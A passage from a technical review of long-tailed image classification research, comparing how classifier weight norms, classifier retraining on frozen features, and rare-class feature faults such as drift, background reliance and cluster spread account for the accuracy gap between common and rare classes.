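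On CIFAR-100-LT, the method raised Few accuracy from 13.3 to 35.7 percent and lowered Many accuracy from 77.5 to 71.9 percent, so the gap fell from 64.2 to 36.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the logarithm, since overall accuracy was 54.6 percent without the cosine term and 54.8 percent with it. Increasing λ from 0.05 to 0.2 raised Few accuracy from 33.5 to 36.1 percent but lowered accuracy on common classes, and the full-strength target, with λ = 1, performed poorly. On ImageNet-LT, the method reached 64.2 percent on Many classes and 40.2 percent on Few classes, which left a gap of 24.0 points.

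In 2026, Zhang, Li and Zhu proposed self-adaptive monotonic normalisation, a version that needs less tuning. It splits each weight vector into a direction and a length and learns both during a second stage with fixed features. The only rule is that a rarer class can't have a shorter vector than a more common one. An algorithm called pool adjacent violators enforces this by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. If the learned values from common to rare are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, it replaces the middle two with 0.4 each. An exponential then turns the values into lengths.

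They argue for longer rare-class weight vectors by treating $e^{z_k}$ as proportional to $P(x \mid k)$, the distribution of features within a class. Multiplying a weight vector by a factor α below 1 raises that distribution to the power α, which flattens it. With α = 0.5, features that were 16 times as likely as others become only four times as likely. They conclude that a short vector means the network has learned little about the class. The algebra is correct for shortening a given vector, but it does not show that training gave rare classes short vectors because the network had learned little about them, and the loss alone does not determine the norms.

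In a retraining experiment on CIFAR-100-LT, Zhang, Li and Zhu started the second stage with longer weight vectors for rare classes and then trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Common classes soon had the longer vectors again. When they applied the monotonic rule, the vectors of rare classes shrank but remained at least as long as those of common classes.

They also applied the rule to the weights and the bias terms separately. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, overall accuracy was as follows.

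| Where the rule applies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 47.4 |
| Bias terms only | 50.6 |
| Weight vectors only | 53.9 |
| Both | 54.0 |

Changing only the weights gained 6.5 points, about twice the 3.2 gained by changing only the biases, which favours the weight-norm account over a pure offset. Changing both gained only 6.6 points, so the two changes seem to correct much the same preference for common classes. The weight directions could also change during this stage, so the 6.5 points can't be attributed to the norms alone.

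The benefit is smaller in networks that already handle imbalance well. GLMC, a method that trains on mixtures of images, reached 56.3 percent on ImageNet-LT, and adding the monotonic rule raised this to 57.7 percent. Medium classes gained 3.7 points, while Few classes, whose vectors the rule favours most, gained only 0.7 points and ended at 31.1 percent. Accuracy on Many classes fell by 0.4 points, so the gap between Many and Few classes narrowed only slightly, from 39.7 to 38.6 points.

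### What the best ordering implies

In the experiments on CIFAR-100-LT, making the tail classes' weight vectors longer than those of common classes worked better than making the norms equal. If shorter tail vectors were the whole problem, equal norms would have worked best. Something else must therefore still have favoured common classes when the norms were equal, and the longer tail vectors compensated for it. This counts against the claim that norm differences explain most of the gap in those networks, but not against adjusting the norms to correct it.

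The success of longer tail vectors shows that equal norms are not enough, but not which other fault the longer vectors correct. Dang and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem lies in the features. But the calculation by Mor and Carmon assumed equally good features for every class, and the best tail vectors were still ten times as long as the head vectors. In that model, the extra length compensates for weight directions estimated from too few examples. A preference for common classes built into the logits would also make longer tail vectors useful.

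Giving rare classes longer vectors is not always best either. The best values of τ for Kang and colleagues were all below 1, which left common classes with the longer vectors. Alshammari and colleagues used τ = 1.0 for a network without weight decay and 1.9 for one with it, both trained on CIFAR-100-LT. The best lengths depend on the vectors' directions and the features learned in training, and equal lengths are not inherently better than others.

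## Experiments that retrain the classifier on fixed features

Rescaling changes the length of each weight vector but keeps the direction set by joint training. If some of those directions are wrong, a new classifier trained on the same features should be more accurate than a rescaled one. The other layers stay frozen, so any improvement comes from information the features already contained.

### Classifier retraining and class means

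Kang and colleagues tested two replacements for the jointly trained classifier. One, classifier retraining (cRT), starts from random weights and trains for ten epochs, sampling every class equally often. This is the procedure that gave nearly equal norms in their measurements. Equal sampling repeats images from rare classes many times. If an epoch draws as many images as ImageNet-LT contains, each class is sampled about 1,160 times in ten epochs, so each image from a five-image class appears about 230 times and each image from the largest class about once.

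The nearest-class-mean classifier, or NCM, needs no further training. It averages the features of the $n_k$ training images in each class and picks the class whose average points closest to the new image's features $x$:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k} x_i, \qquad \text{prediction} = \arg\max_k \cos(x, m_k).$$

The cosine ignores the lengths of the class means, so a common class gets no advantage from a longer vector. The table gives results for the same networks as in the rescaling experiments.

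| Dataset | Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | Overall | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | cRT | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | NCM | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 28.5 |
| Places-LT | cRT | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 | 17.1 |
| Places-LT | NCM | 40.4 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 13.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | cRT | 69.0 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | NCM | 55.5 | 57.9 | 59.3 | 58.2 | −3.8 |

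On ImageNet-LT, cRT raised accuracy on Few classes from 7.7 to 27.4 percent and lowered it on Many classes by 4.1 points. NCM did about as well on Few classes, but its accuracy on Many classes fell by more than twice as much. On iNaturalist, NCM was more accurate on rare classes than on common ones, but its overall accuracy was 3.5 points below the original classifier's. A single average of the features probably represents a common species poorly when its photographs vary a lot.

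When Kang and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small network of one or two hidden layers, accuracy on the Few classes of ImageNet-LT fell from 26.8 percent to between 23.7 and 25.1 percent. They took this to mean that the features were already discriminative enough. Overfitting explains the drop equally well, since a larger classifier can more easily memorise a dozen repeated images.

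### Does imbalance harm the features?

If poor features caused the accuracy gap, retraining more of the network on balanced samples might improve them. Kang and colleagues tried this with their ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT.

| Retrained part | Many | Medium | Few | Overall | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 | 30.9 |
| Whole network, a tenth of the learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 | 39.1 |
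| Last block and classifier | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 36.9 |
| Classifier only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 | 34.5 |

Retraining only the classifier gave the best overall accuracy and the best accuracy on Few classes. Retraining the whole network at the full learning rate gave the narrowest gap, but only because accuracy on Many classes fell by more than ten points.

They also varied how the network samples images while it learns its features. The probability of drawing an image from class $j$ was

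$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}},$$

where $q = 1$ keeps the natural proportions, $q = 0$ makes all classes equally likely and $q = 1/2$ lies in between. A fourth scheme moved gradually from natural to equal sampling. In joint training, all three alternatives helped rare classes. Few accuracy was 7.7 percent with natural sampling, 15.5 with equal sampling, 17.0 with the square root and 19.4 with the gradual scheme.

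The ranking of the sampling schemes changed when Kang and colleagues froze the features and trained a new classifier. Features learned with natural sampling then gave the best accuracy overall and on the Medium and Few classes. Apparently, the other schemes had helped by changing the classifier but had made the features somewhat worse. Kang and colleagues concluded that class imbalance might not be an issue for learning good features.

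The experiment supports only the claim that natural sampling produces the best features of the four schemes. Those features may still work badly for rare classes, because all four schemes use the same images, including the same dozen or so per Few class, and none can show the network a pose or background that those images lack. The part-by-part comparison has the same limitation, because the method that failed to improve the features was prone to overfitting.

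A network can learn better features from the same images with natural sampling, though mostly for classes that already do well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Class Activation Maps for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, trained a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT for 200 epochs with either an ordinary classifier or one whose weight vectors all had length 0.5. They then froze each network and retrained a linear classifier with equal sampling. Features learned with the fixed-length classifier gave 66.0 percent accuracy on Many classes and 46.7 on Medium, compared with 64.0 and 45.5 for those learned with the ordinary one. Few accuracy differed little, at 26.7 percent compared with 26.2.

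### Norms or directions

Retraining a classifier changes both the norms and the directions of its weights, while learnable scaling changes only the norms. On ImageNet-LT, scaling reached 49.9 percent overall accuracy, compared with about 49.5 for full retraining (cRT). Variation between runs may account for part of this small difference, since Kang and colleagues give 49.4, 49.5 and 49.6 percent for cRT in different tables. But scaling was also more accurate on all six of their larger ResNets and ResNeXts, by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and on Places-LT and iNaturalist.

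The comparison shows that retraining on the few images of each rare class does not find better directions for the weight vectors than joint training did, though better ones may still exist. Full retraining can produce any classifier that scaling can, so its lower accuracy must come from how it learns. Both methods use the same few images of each rare class, but full retraining has to estimate about two million weights, while scaling estimates only 1,000 factors.

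Another classifier from the same paper also casts doubt on the idea that norms explain the gap. It scores classes by cosine similarity, so the second stage can adjust only the directions of the weight vectors. Its accuracy was 60.4 percent on Many classes, 29.3 percent on Few classes and 49.7 percent overall. On these features, accuracy was almost the same whether the second stage adjusted the norms, the directions or both.

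Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by also training a network in which every weight vector had length one from the start.

| Network | Stage | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Joint training | 66.4 | 40.1 | 12.0 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | After retraining | 64.0 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 37.8 |
| Unit norms | Joint training | 66.5 | 39.8 | 14.0 | 52.5 |
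| Unit norms | After retraining | 64.3 | 45.3 | 25.1 | 39.2 |

Equal norms narrowed the gap by only 1.9 points, much as Hasegawa and Sato found with fixed classifiers. Retraining then raised Few accuracy by 11.1 points in the network trained with equal norms, compared with 14.2 points in the ordinary one. Most of the benefit of retraining therefore cannot come from removing long weight vectors for common classes. Some of the 11.1 points may come from slightly longer vectors for rare classes, which were possible because the retrained classifier was an ordinary linear one.

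Reducing the shared length of the vectors from 1 to 0.5 also raised overall accuracy after joint training from 46.6 to 48.1 percent. The shared length affects how confident the softmax probabilities are, and therefore how much each image changes the features during training.

For a few images, Zhang and colleagues plotted which regions contributed most to a class's score. The network computes features at each location and then averages them, so the dot product of each location's features with the class's weight vector gives a map of these contributions. Changing the vector's norm scales the whole map but does not move its peak. For rare classes, the peak often fell on irrelevant parts of the image. This suggests a fault in the weight vectors' directions or in the features, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how common the fault is.

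### Retraining a cosine classifier

In July 2026, Terven and colleagues reported experiments that removed weight norms from both stages of training by giving every network a cosine classifier, with the cosine multiplied by a fixed scale of 30. Their method, BS-cRT, starts with Balanced Softmax, which is the logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues with $\tau = 1$. During training it adds $\ln \pi_c$, the logarithm of the class's training frequency, to each logit $z_c$. At test time the network uses the plain logits. The second stage freezes the features and trains the classifier further from its existing weights for 40 epochs, using the same loss. Each batch contains eight images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes.

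The table shows averages over three runs of a ResNet-50, including ordinary training with cross-entropy and ordinary cRT.

| Dataset | Training | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 68.8 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | cRT | 65.2 | 50.5 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | BS-cRT | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
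| Places-LT | Cross-entropy | 39.2 | 18.5 | 6.6 | 21.4 |
| Places-LT | cRT | 39.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT | BS-cRT | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

The second stage of BS-cRT raised accuracy on rare (Few) classes by 6.92 points on ImageNet-LT and 9.78 on Places-LT. Few accuracy rose in every run on all eight combinations of dataset and imbalance tested. But the second stage also lowered accuracy on common (Many) classes, by 9.1 points on ImageNet-LT and 10.6 on Places-LT. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell by 1.6 points.

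The Few accuracies here are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. In every row, the overall accuracy is within 0.1 point of the plain average of the three groups, which suggests that each group holds about a third of the classes. With the standard group sizes, the overall accuracy in the cross-entropy row for ImageNet-LT would be 52.2 percent instead of 46.0. The Few group here probably includes nearly 200 classes that others count as Medium, so its accuracy starts much higher.

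The design also corrects for class frequency twice. Balanced Softmax compensates for data in their natural proportions, but the second stage samples all classes equally and keeps the compensation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the lowest loss would then come from

$$z_y = \ln P(x \mid y) - \ln \pi_y + \text{constant},$$

whereas the best logits for a balanced test set are $\ln P(x \mid y)$ alone. Such a classifier would choose the rarest class in ImageNet-LT over the most common one even for an image that fits the common class 200 times better. A cosine classifier without bias terms can only approximate this, by tilting its vectors relative to whatever direction the features share. Still, the double correction predicts what happened on ImageNet-LT, where Few accuracy rose while Many and overall accuracy fell. Terven and colleagues did not test other losses in the second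 stage, so the 6.92 points may reflect a deliberate tilt towards rare classes more than a repair of bad directions.

Their ordinary cRT runs are better evidence about directions because they use cross-entropy in both stages and so correct for class imbalance only once. On ImageNet-LT, Few accuracy was 10.1 points higher than after cross-entropy training alone, and Many accuracy was 3.7 points lower. On Places-LT, Few accuracy was 7.1 points higher and Many accuracy only 0.3 points lower. Norms played no part in any of these networks, so much of the preference for common classes must have come from the directions. The networks trained with cross-entropy alone also had equal norms, yet their accuracy gap on ImageNet-LT was 46.4 points.

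Terven and colleagues also extended their method with artificial examples to try to improve the boundaries of rare classes. For each training image, they picked the rival class with the highest score, moved the image's features towards that rival until it and the true class scored about equally, and penalised the classifier if the true class did not score higher there by a set margin. In the first version, they set the margin in units of cosine but compared it with logits 30 times as large. The training loss rose almost a hundredfold, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT fell from about 40 to 24 percent.

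Correcting the units stabilised training but did not make the extension useful. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, Few accuracy was 20.7 percent with the artificial examples and 25.1 percent without them, while overall accuracy was almost the same. Terven and colleagues suggest that the strongest rival of a rare image is usually a common class, so the artificial examples lie near that class's features and pull the rare class's vector towards them. Choosing rivals at random avoided the loss, but this was tested in a single run. Features and norms were identical with and without the artificial examples, so the 4.4-point difference on rare classes came from the directions of the class vectors alone.

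### Softer targets in the second stage

Zhong and colleagues keep the standard two stages but change the labels used for retraining. With ordinary cross-entropy, a classifier that already gets an image right can usually lower its loss further by lengthening its weight vectors. They argue that this makes the norms grow most for head classes, because those classes have so many examples, and that the network becomes overconfident about them.

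Label smoothing removes that incentive. For $K$ classes, it lowers the target probability of the correct class to $1 - \delta + \delta/K$ and raises the target for each other class to $\delta/K$. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by a finite amount. With 1,000 classes, that amount is 9.1 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 3.1 for $\delta = 0.98$.

Zhong and colleagues smooth the labels of common classes more than those of rare ones. In their second stage, they keep the weight vectors from the first stage, multiply each by a learned factor and add a learned shift, which combines scaling with retraining. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2024) applies strong smoothing while retraining the classifier, and reports that overall accuracy rises with the amount of smoothing. Sun and colleagues published the method in 2025 as Label Over-Smooth. Terven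 and colleagues list its accuracy on ImageNet-LT as 54.4 percent overall and 42.3 percent on Few classes. The original cRT reached 49.6 percent overall and 27.4 percent on Few classes.

The two results come from different training recipes, so smoothing may account for only part of the difference. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* notes that the second stage's learning rate and weight decay can change accuracy significantly, and tuning them poorly would make retraining look worse than it is. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the half-point difference between cRT and learnable scaling.

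### Choosing the directions in advance

Retraining fixes the features and trains the classifier. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, did the reverse. Before training, they fixed the classifier's weight directions as a simplex equiangular tight frame, which spreads them evenly, and then trained only the features. Hasegawa and Sato later used the same design. If joint training fails mainly because it merges or misplaces the vectors of rare classes, fixing the directions should prevent the failure.

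Yang and colleagues start from the pulls and pushes in the gradient of cross-entropy. When a class has very few images, the pushes dominate, and because two rare classes receive nearly the same pushes, their classifier vectors drift together. Fixing the classifier prevents this drift. They prove that, if the features can take any position within a length limit, every optimal solution places each class's training features exactly along that class's fixed vector, whatever the imbalance. Like the other models with free features, their model does not include test images.

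They also replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss that only pulls features towards the correct vector:

$$\ell_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{E_W E_H}}\left(w_y^\top h - \sqrt{E_W E_H}\right)^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the feature vector and $\sqrt{E_W}$ and $\sqrt{E_H}$ are the chosen lengths of weights and features. The results on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50 depend heavily on training time.

| Training epochs | Learned classifier, cross-entropy | Fixed directions, squared loss | Difference |
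|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34.6 | 41.8 | +7.2 |
| 120 | 41.9 | 43.2 | +1.3 |
| 150 | 42.5 | 43.8 | +1.3 |
| 180 | 44.3 | 44.7 | +0.4 |

After 180 epochs the advantage had almost disappeared. Fixing the directions seems mainly to save the training time otherwise needed to spread the weight vectors apart. cRT raised the accuracy of Kang and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 41.6 to 47.3 percent, so adapting the classifier to the features helped more than training the features to fit an ideal classifier.

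On CIFAR-10, the fixed classifier helped with ordinary cross-entropy at imbalance factors of 50 and 100, but at 200 it helped only with the squared loss. In practice, Yang and colleagues set the length of each fixed vector according to class frequency, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of equal norms. They report only overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT, so the change in the gap between common and rare classes is unknown there.

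A weaker constraint lets the classifier learn but keeps each weight vector close to the mean of its class. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tested three ways to do this. The first adds the average of $1 - \cos(w_c, \mu_c)$ to the loss, where $\mu_c$ is the class mean measured from the overall mean. The second rotates a weight vector towards its class mean whenever the angle between them grows too large, and the third removes the part of each update that would increase the angle. When they reversed the sign of the added loss term, which pushes weights and means apart, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell, in agreement with their theory that misalignment is harmful.

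In ordinary training with plain cross-entropy, aligning the classifier vectors with the class means raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 44.3 percent to at most 44.8 percent. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, it raised accuracy from 42.1 percent to at most 44.3 percent. Because these gains are so small, misaligned vectors are unlikely to be the main cause of a gap of 50 points or more. However, the class means come from training images, so a vector that matches the average of twelve training photographs may still not match the average of the test photographs.

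### Classifiers fitted on balanced data

Every classifier discussed so far was trained on the same few rare-class images used to train the features. When such a classifier fails on a rare class, the features may not separate that class from others, or they may separate it but the classifier has too few examples to find the boundary. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by freezing features learned from long-tailed data and fitting a new classifier on plentiful data for every class.

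*Distribution Alignment* (2021) takes a network trained on ImageNet-LT, freezes its features and refits the classifier on the full, balanced ImageNet, which has more than a thousand images for most classes. The resulting accuracy is an upper limit for methods that change only a linear classifier. Existing two-stage methods were less accurate than this, and the paper concludes that the classifier was their bottleneck. It then proposes a function that adjusts the class scores separately for each image.

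Some of the improvement at the ceiling comes from removing a preference for common classes, which a better correction could also do. The rest comes from estimating rare-class boundaries from a thousand images instead of twelve, which no correction can reproduce. Theory from Stromberg and colleagues suggests this second part could be large, since no reweighting can equalise the errors when the rare class has too few examples for the number of features.

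The comparison between common and rare classes is also slightly uneven. The network had already trained on nearly all the ImageNet images of its largest classes, and features of familiar images tend to cluster more tightly than those of new ones. For the rarest classes, almost every image was new, so the refitted classifier learned from features much like those in the test set. The experiment may therefore underestimate the ceiling for common classes and the remaining gap between common and rare classes.

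The main text of *Distribution Alignment* plots the ceiling but gives no number for it, so the exact share of the gap that a perfect linear classifier would remove is not published there. The retraining experiments provide a minimum. On ImageNet-LT, cRT removed 41 percent of the gap and NCM removed 51 percent in Kang and colleagues' ResNeXt-50. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network, they removed 31 and 41 percent. Part of these reductions came from lower accuracy on common classes. The rise in Few accuracy alone closed between 26 and 35 percent of the original gap in these four results, and 40 percent with τ-normalisation on Kang and colleagues' network.

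Researchers have recovered a quarter to two fifths of the deficit on rare classes without changing the features or adding images, so at least that much of it comes from the classifier. The true share could be considerably larger. Separate accuracies on the Many and Few classes for the classifier refitted on balanced data would narrow the range. If Few accuracy rose from about 30 to near 60 percent, the features would be good enough, and most of the remaining deficit would come from having too little data to train the classifier. If it stayed near 35 percent, no linear classifier on these features could close the gap, however its weight vectors were scaled or turned.

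## Measurements of the features of rare classes

Retraining a classifier on frozen features shows how much of the accuracy gap better weights can remove, but not what is wrong with the features. Several studies have looked for specific faults by comparing the features of common and rare classes. Most of them examine a trained network and find that some fault gets worse as classes get smaller, which is only a correlation. Few change the features while keeping the classifier and its training procedure the same, which is necessary to show that the fault lowers accuracy.

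### The shift between training and test images

Networks often recognise nearly all the training images of a rare class but few of its test images. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020) reported this overfitting in convolutional networks and attributed it to feature deviation, in which the network gives a rare class's test images different features from its training images. The classifier's boundaries are fitted to the training features, so they don't suit the test images.

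*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. The network's training accuracy, averaged over classes, was at least 99.6 percent, so its training accuracy on the 30 or so Few classes was more than 98 percent even if all its errors fell there. Its test accuracy on those classes was only 33.3 percent, even after logit adjustment. The main run reached 74.7 percent on test images of Many classes. Accuracy therefore fell by about 65 points between training and test images for Few classes, and by about 25 points for Many classes.

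Weight norms alone are unlikely to explain these figures. A class has the same weight vector for training and test images, so if a short vector were enough to cause the errors, the network would misclassify the training images too. Short vectors could not have contributed to the errors in this network, because Hwang and colleagues fixed every weight vector at length one.

In other networks, norms can matter in combination with a shift in features between training and test images. Suppose the weight vectors of a head class and a tail class are at right angles, and the head vector is twice as long. The boundary then lies about 27 degrees from the tail vector, instead of the 45 degrees it would be with equal norms. Training images whose features lie 5 degrees from the tail vector are classified correctly in both cases. A test image whose features have moved 35 degrees towards the head vector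 is misclassified only if the norms are unequal, and one whose features have moved 50 degrees is misclassified either way. Rescaling can therefore correct errors on images with a moderate shift, which may be why it closes part of the accuracy gap.

The argument applies only to networks that fit their training images from rare classes. The evidence comes from CIFAR networks trained for 200 epochs or more, but a network trained on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs may still misclassify many of its training images from rare classes.

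*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) measured the shift as the distance between a class's average training and test features. The distance grew as the number of training images fell. Sampling noise alone would produce some of this trend. Even if training and test features follow the same distribution, an average of five images is typically ten times as far from the true class average as an average of 500. More images for the classifier would fix that part of the problem, so that part is not evidence of poor features.

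However, the test features of tail classes tended to drift towards similar head classes, often several at once, and noise does not explain that direction. The paper's remedy estimates the drift and adjusts the training features to compensate, which also changes what the classifier learns from. The drift measurements are observational and come from trained networks.

Two other results are consistent with this pattern but do not test its cause. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) also measures how features differ between training and test data, and finds that having few examples is a particular problem because the network needs varied ones. Hasegawa and Sato found that rare classes have longer feature vectors in training images but not in test images.

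### Crowded directions and weak channels

Rare classes might also have too little room in feature space. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving long-tail classification via decoupling and regularisation*, argue that evening out the weight norms leaves the features of rare classes crowded together. They measure the space of class $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CS}_i = \|w_i\| \sum_{j} \arccos(\hat w_i^\top \hat w_j),$$

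where $\hat w_i$ is the weight direction. A class has little space if its vector is short or if it points in nearly the same direction as many others.

On CIFAR-100-LT, Gao and colleagues found that classes had very uneven amounts of space after ordinary training. When they fixed all the norms during training, the angles between weight vectors shrank, the features became much shorter and accuracy fell. Equal norms do not always lower accuracy. Hasegawa and Sato's classifier, which had fixed, evenly spread weight vectors, slightly raised accuracy in all three groups on ImageNet-LT. One difference is that their classifier also fixed the angles.

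The sum of angles describes the classifier's weight vectors, so it is at best indirect evidence about features. Gao and colleagues' method spreads the weight vectors apart, fixes their norms, adds larger margins for rare classes and penalises short features. It beat the best earlier methods on CIFAR-100-LT by about 1.3 to 1.4 points, but it changes both the classifier and the features.

*Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition* examines individual feature channels, the separate numbers that make up a feature vector. Its main example is a photograph of a fountain pen, a rare class, which the network misclassifies as an eraser, a common one. The paper uses the classifier's weights to find channels that matter for only one of the two classes. The network had channels specific to fountain pens, but they were much weaker than those specific to erasers.

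The paper traces the weakness to batch normalisation, a layer that standardises each channel and then rescales it:

$$y_k = \gamma_k \hat x_k + \beta_k .$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the standardised value of channel $k$, so the output has a mean of about $\beta_k$ and a standard deviation of about $\gamma_k$. Common classes supply most of the images that train these two parameters. Channels useful only for a rare class may therefore end up with small values of both.

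To even out the channels, the method replaces the vector of scales $\gamma$ with $g\,\tilde\gamma/\|\tilde\gamma\|$, where $g$ is a single learned number, and treats $\beta$ the same way. The new form can express any set of scales that the old one could, so it changes only how training proceeds. As $g$ grows, the gradient pushes large entries of $\tilde\gamma$ down more strongly than small ones. The paper reports higher accuracy on rare classes without a loss on common ones. However, the full method also corrects the logits, so its results do not isolate the effect of changing the features.

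An error caused by a weak channel could count as a problem with either the features or the classifier. Doubling a channel and halving every classifier weight attached to it leaves all the logits unchanged, so a linear classifier with enough data could make up for a weak channel by giving it larger weights. With a dozen images and a penalty on large weights, training may not make those weights large enough.

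### Reliance on backgrounds

If all twelve training photographs of a snow fox show snow, the snow predicts the class as well as the fox does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OFBD* that networks rely more on such cues for rare classes, because common classes appear against many backgrounds.

They divided each image into object and background with a heat map from a pretrained network. They then tracked what share of the gradient fell on the background:

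$$R = \frac{G_{\text{background}}}{G_{\text{object}} + G_{\text{background}}} .$$

During ordinary training on CIFAR-100-LT, this share rose from its early level by 0.4 points for Many classes, 0.8 for Medium and 3.6 for Few. The trend fits their argument, though 3.6 points is small compared with the 56-point accuracy gap.

Their other measurement is weaker. They measured the distance between each class's average background feature and the same average in a second network trained on balanced data, and found 0.79 for Many classes and 0.86 for Few. But the same channel can represent different things in separately trained networks, so even two networks trained on balanced data would probably differ considerably. This mismatch may account for most of the 0.79 for Many classes.

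Chen and colleagues also tested a method with two parts. The first keeps a region of each image that contains the object and replaces the rest with another image. The second reduces the contribution of locations that look like background when the network averages its feature map. They added both parts to existing methods without changing each method's network, loss, classifier, sampling or training schedule. The table gives results on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. BCL trains features by comparing pairs of images, and MKP is a method from 2026.

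| Method | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.2 | 37.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 |
| Cross-entropy with background method | 65.5 | 42.1 | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| BCL | 66.9 | 52.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| BCL with background method | 66.8 | 53.5 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| MKP | 67.3 | 54.9 | 34.9 | 32.4 |
| MKP with background method | 67.6 | 56.0 | 37.3 | 30.3 |

Accuracy on Few classes rose by 14.8 points with ordinary cross-entropy, and accuracy on Many classes stayed about the same. When Alshammari and colleagues equalised the norms of a network trained without weight decay on the same data, accuracy rose by 14.5 points on Few classes but fell by 4.6 points on Many classes. A change aimed at the features can therefore help rare classes as much as equalising the norms does, with a smaller loss of accuracy on common classes.

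This is the best evidence in this section that poor features cause part of the gap, but it does not fully separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier. The classifier's training procedure stays the same, but it learns from altered images and features, so its weights change too. The method might have made the weight norms more even, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

Whether backgrounds explain the improvement is less certain. If they did, keeping an accurate outline of the object should work well, but with BCL, outlines from a segmentation model gave 52.4 percent overall accuracy, barely more than the 52.2 percent for randomly chosen regions. A selector trained to find useful regions gave 54.2 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that complete outlines leave too little background to vary. The method also raised accuracy on balanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100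 and ImageNet by 1.4 to 2.1 points, so part of the benefit is unrelated to class imbalance.

A test on ImageNet-LT shows more directly that networks use backgrounds. A BCL network recognised 20.2 percent of images from the background alone, whereas guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 percent. When Chen and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the network recognised 31.2 percent of images, and their method raised this to 38.2 percent. They do not separate these results by class size, so the test does not show whether networks rely on backgrounds more for rare classes.

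### Similar classes and tight clusters

Many rare classes look like a common class. On CIFAR-100-LT, Hwang and colleagues found that their network confused streetcars (11 training images) with buses (262), and whales (6) with dolphins (119). They attribute these errors more to visual similarity than to class imbalance.

Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. If the network confused streetcars and buses only because they look alike, it should call buses streetcars about as often as the reverse. Hwang and colleagues describe the results for head classes as almost perfect, which suggests that the errors ran mostly one way. This fits the drift of rare test features towards similar head classes, but it would also fit a classifier that favours common classes. The confusions alone therefore cannot show whether the features or the classifier is at fault.

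Hwang and colleagues mainly study how tightly the features of a class should cluster. Under full neural collapse, all the training images of a class have the same features. They argue that this harms rare classes and propose partial collapse, in which common classes cluster tightly and rare classes keep some variety. They measure the spread of a class as the average squared distance of its features from the class mean.

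On test images from CIFAR-100-LT, a network trained without the proposed loss had 1.33 times as much feature spread in Few classes as in Many classes. The ratio was 1.01 on iNaturalist 2018, where the accuracy gap is much smaller. With the proposed loss, the ratio on CIFAR-100-LT increased to 1.76, but Few accuracy also rose, from 26.7 to 31.7 percent. Greater relative spread in rare classes can therefore accompany either higher or lower accuracy, so these results don't establish that scattered features cause the gap.

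The higher accuracy doesn't clearly support partial collapse either. The loss requires a larger margin for rare classes during training but not at test time. It can therefore shift predictions towards rare classes, as a logit-adjusted loss can, even if the spread of features doesn't change.

In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues tested the spread more directly by adding a penalty of strength λ that pulls the training features of Few classes towards their class means. They kept the class weight vectors fixed, with equal norms and evenly spaced directions. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-100-LT, with spread on a normalised scale.

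| λ | Spread in training images | Spread in test images | Few accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.333 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.293 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.275 | 30.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.267 | 29.7 |

Even without the penalty, the test features of Few classes were about 80 times as spread out as the training features. Tightening the clusters also reduced the spread of the test features, but accuracy fell in all three runs, so the test features must have become worse placed relative to the boundaries. Since the class weight vectors did not change, this is one of the few experiments to show that a change in features can alter accuracy on rare classes. The drop was only 3.7 points, however, and the experiment does not show how much of the original gap better features would remove.

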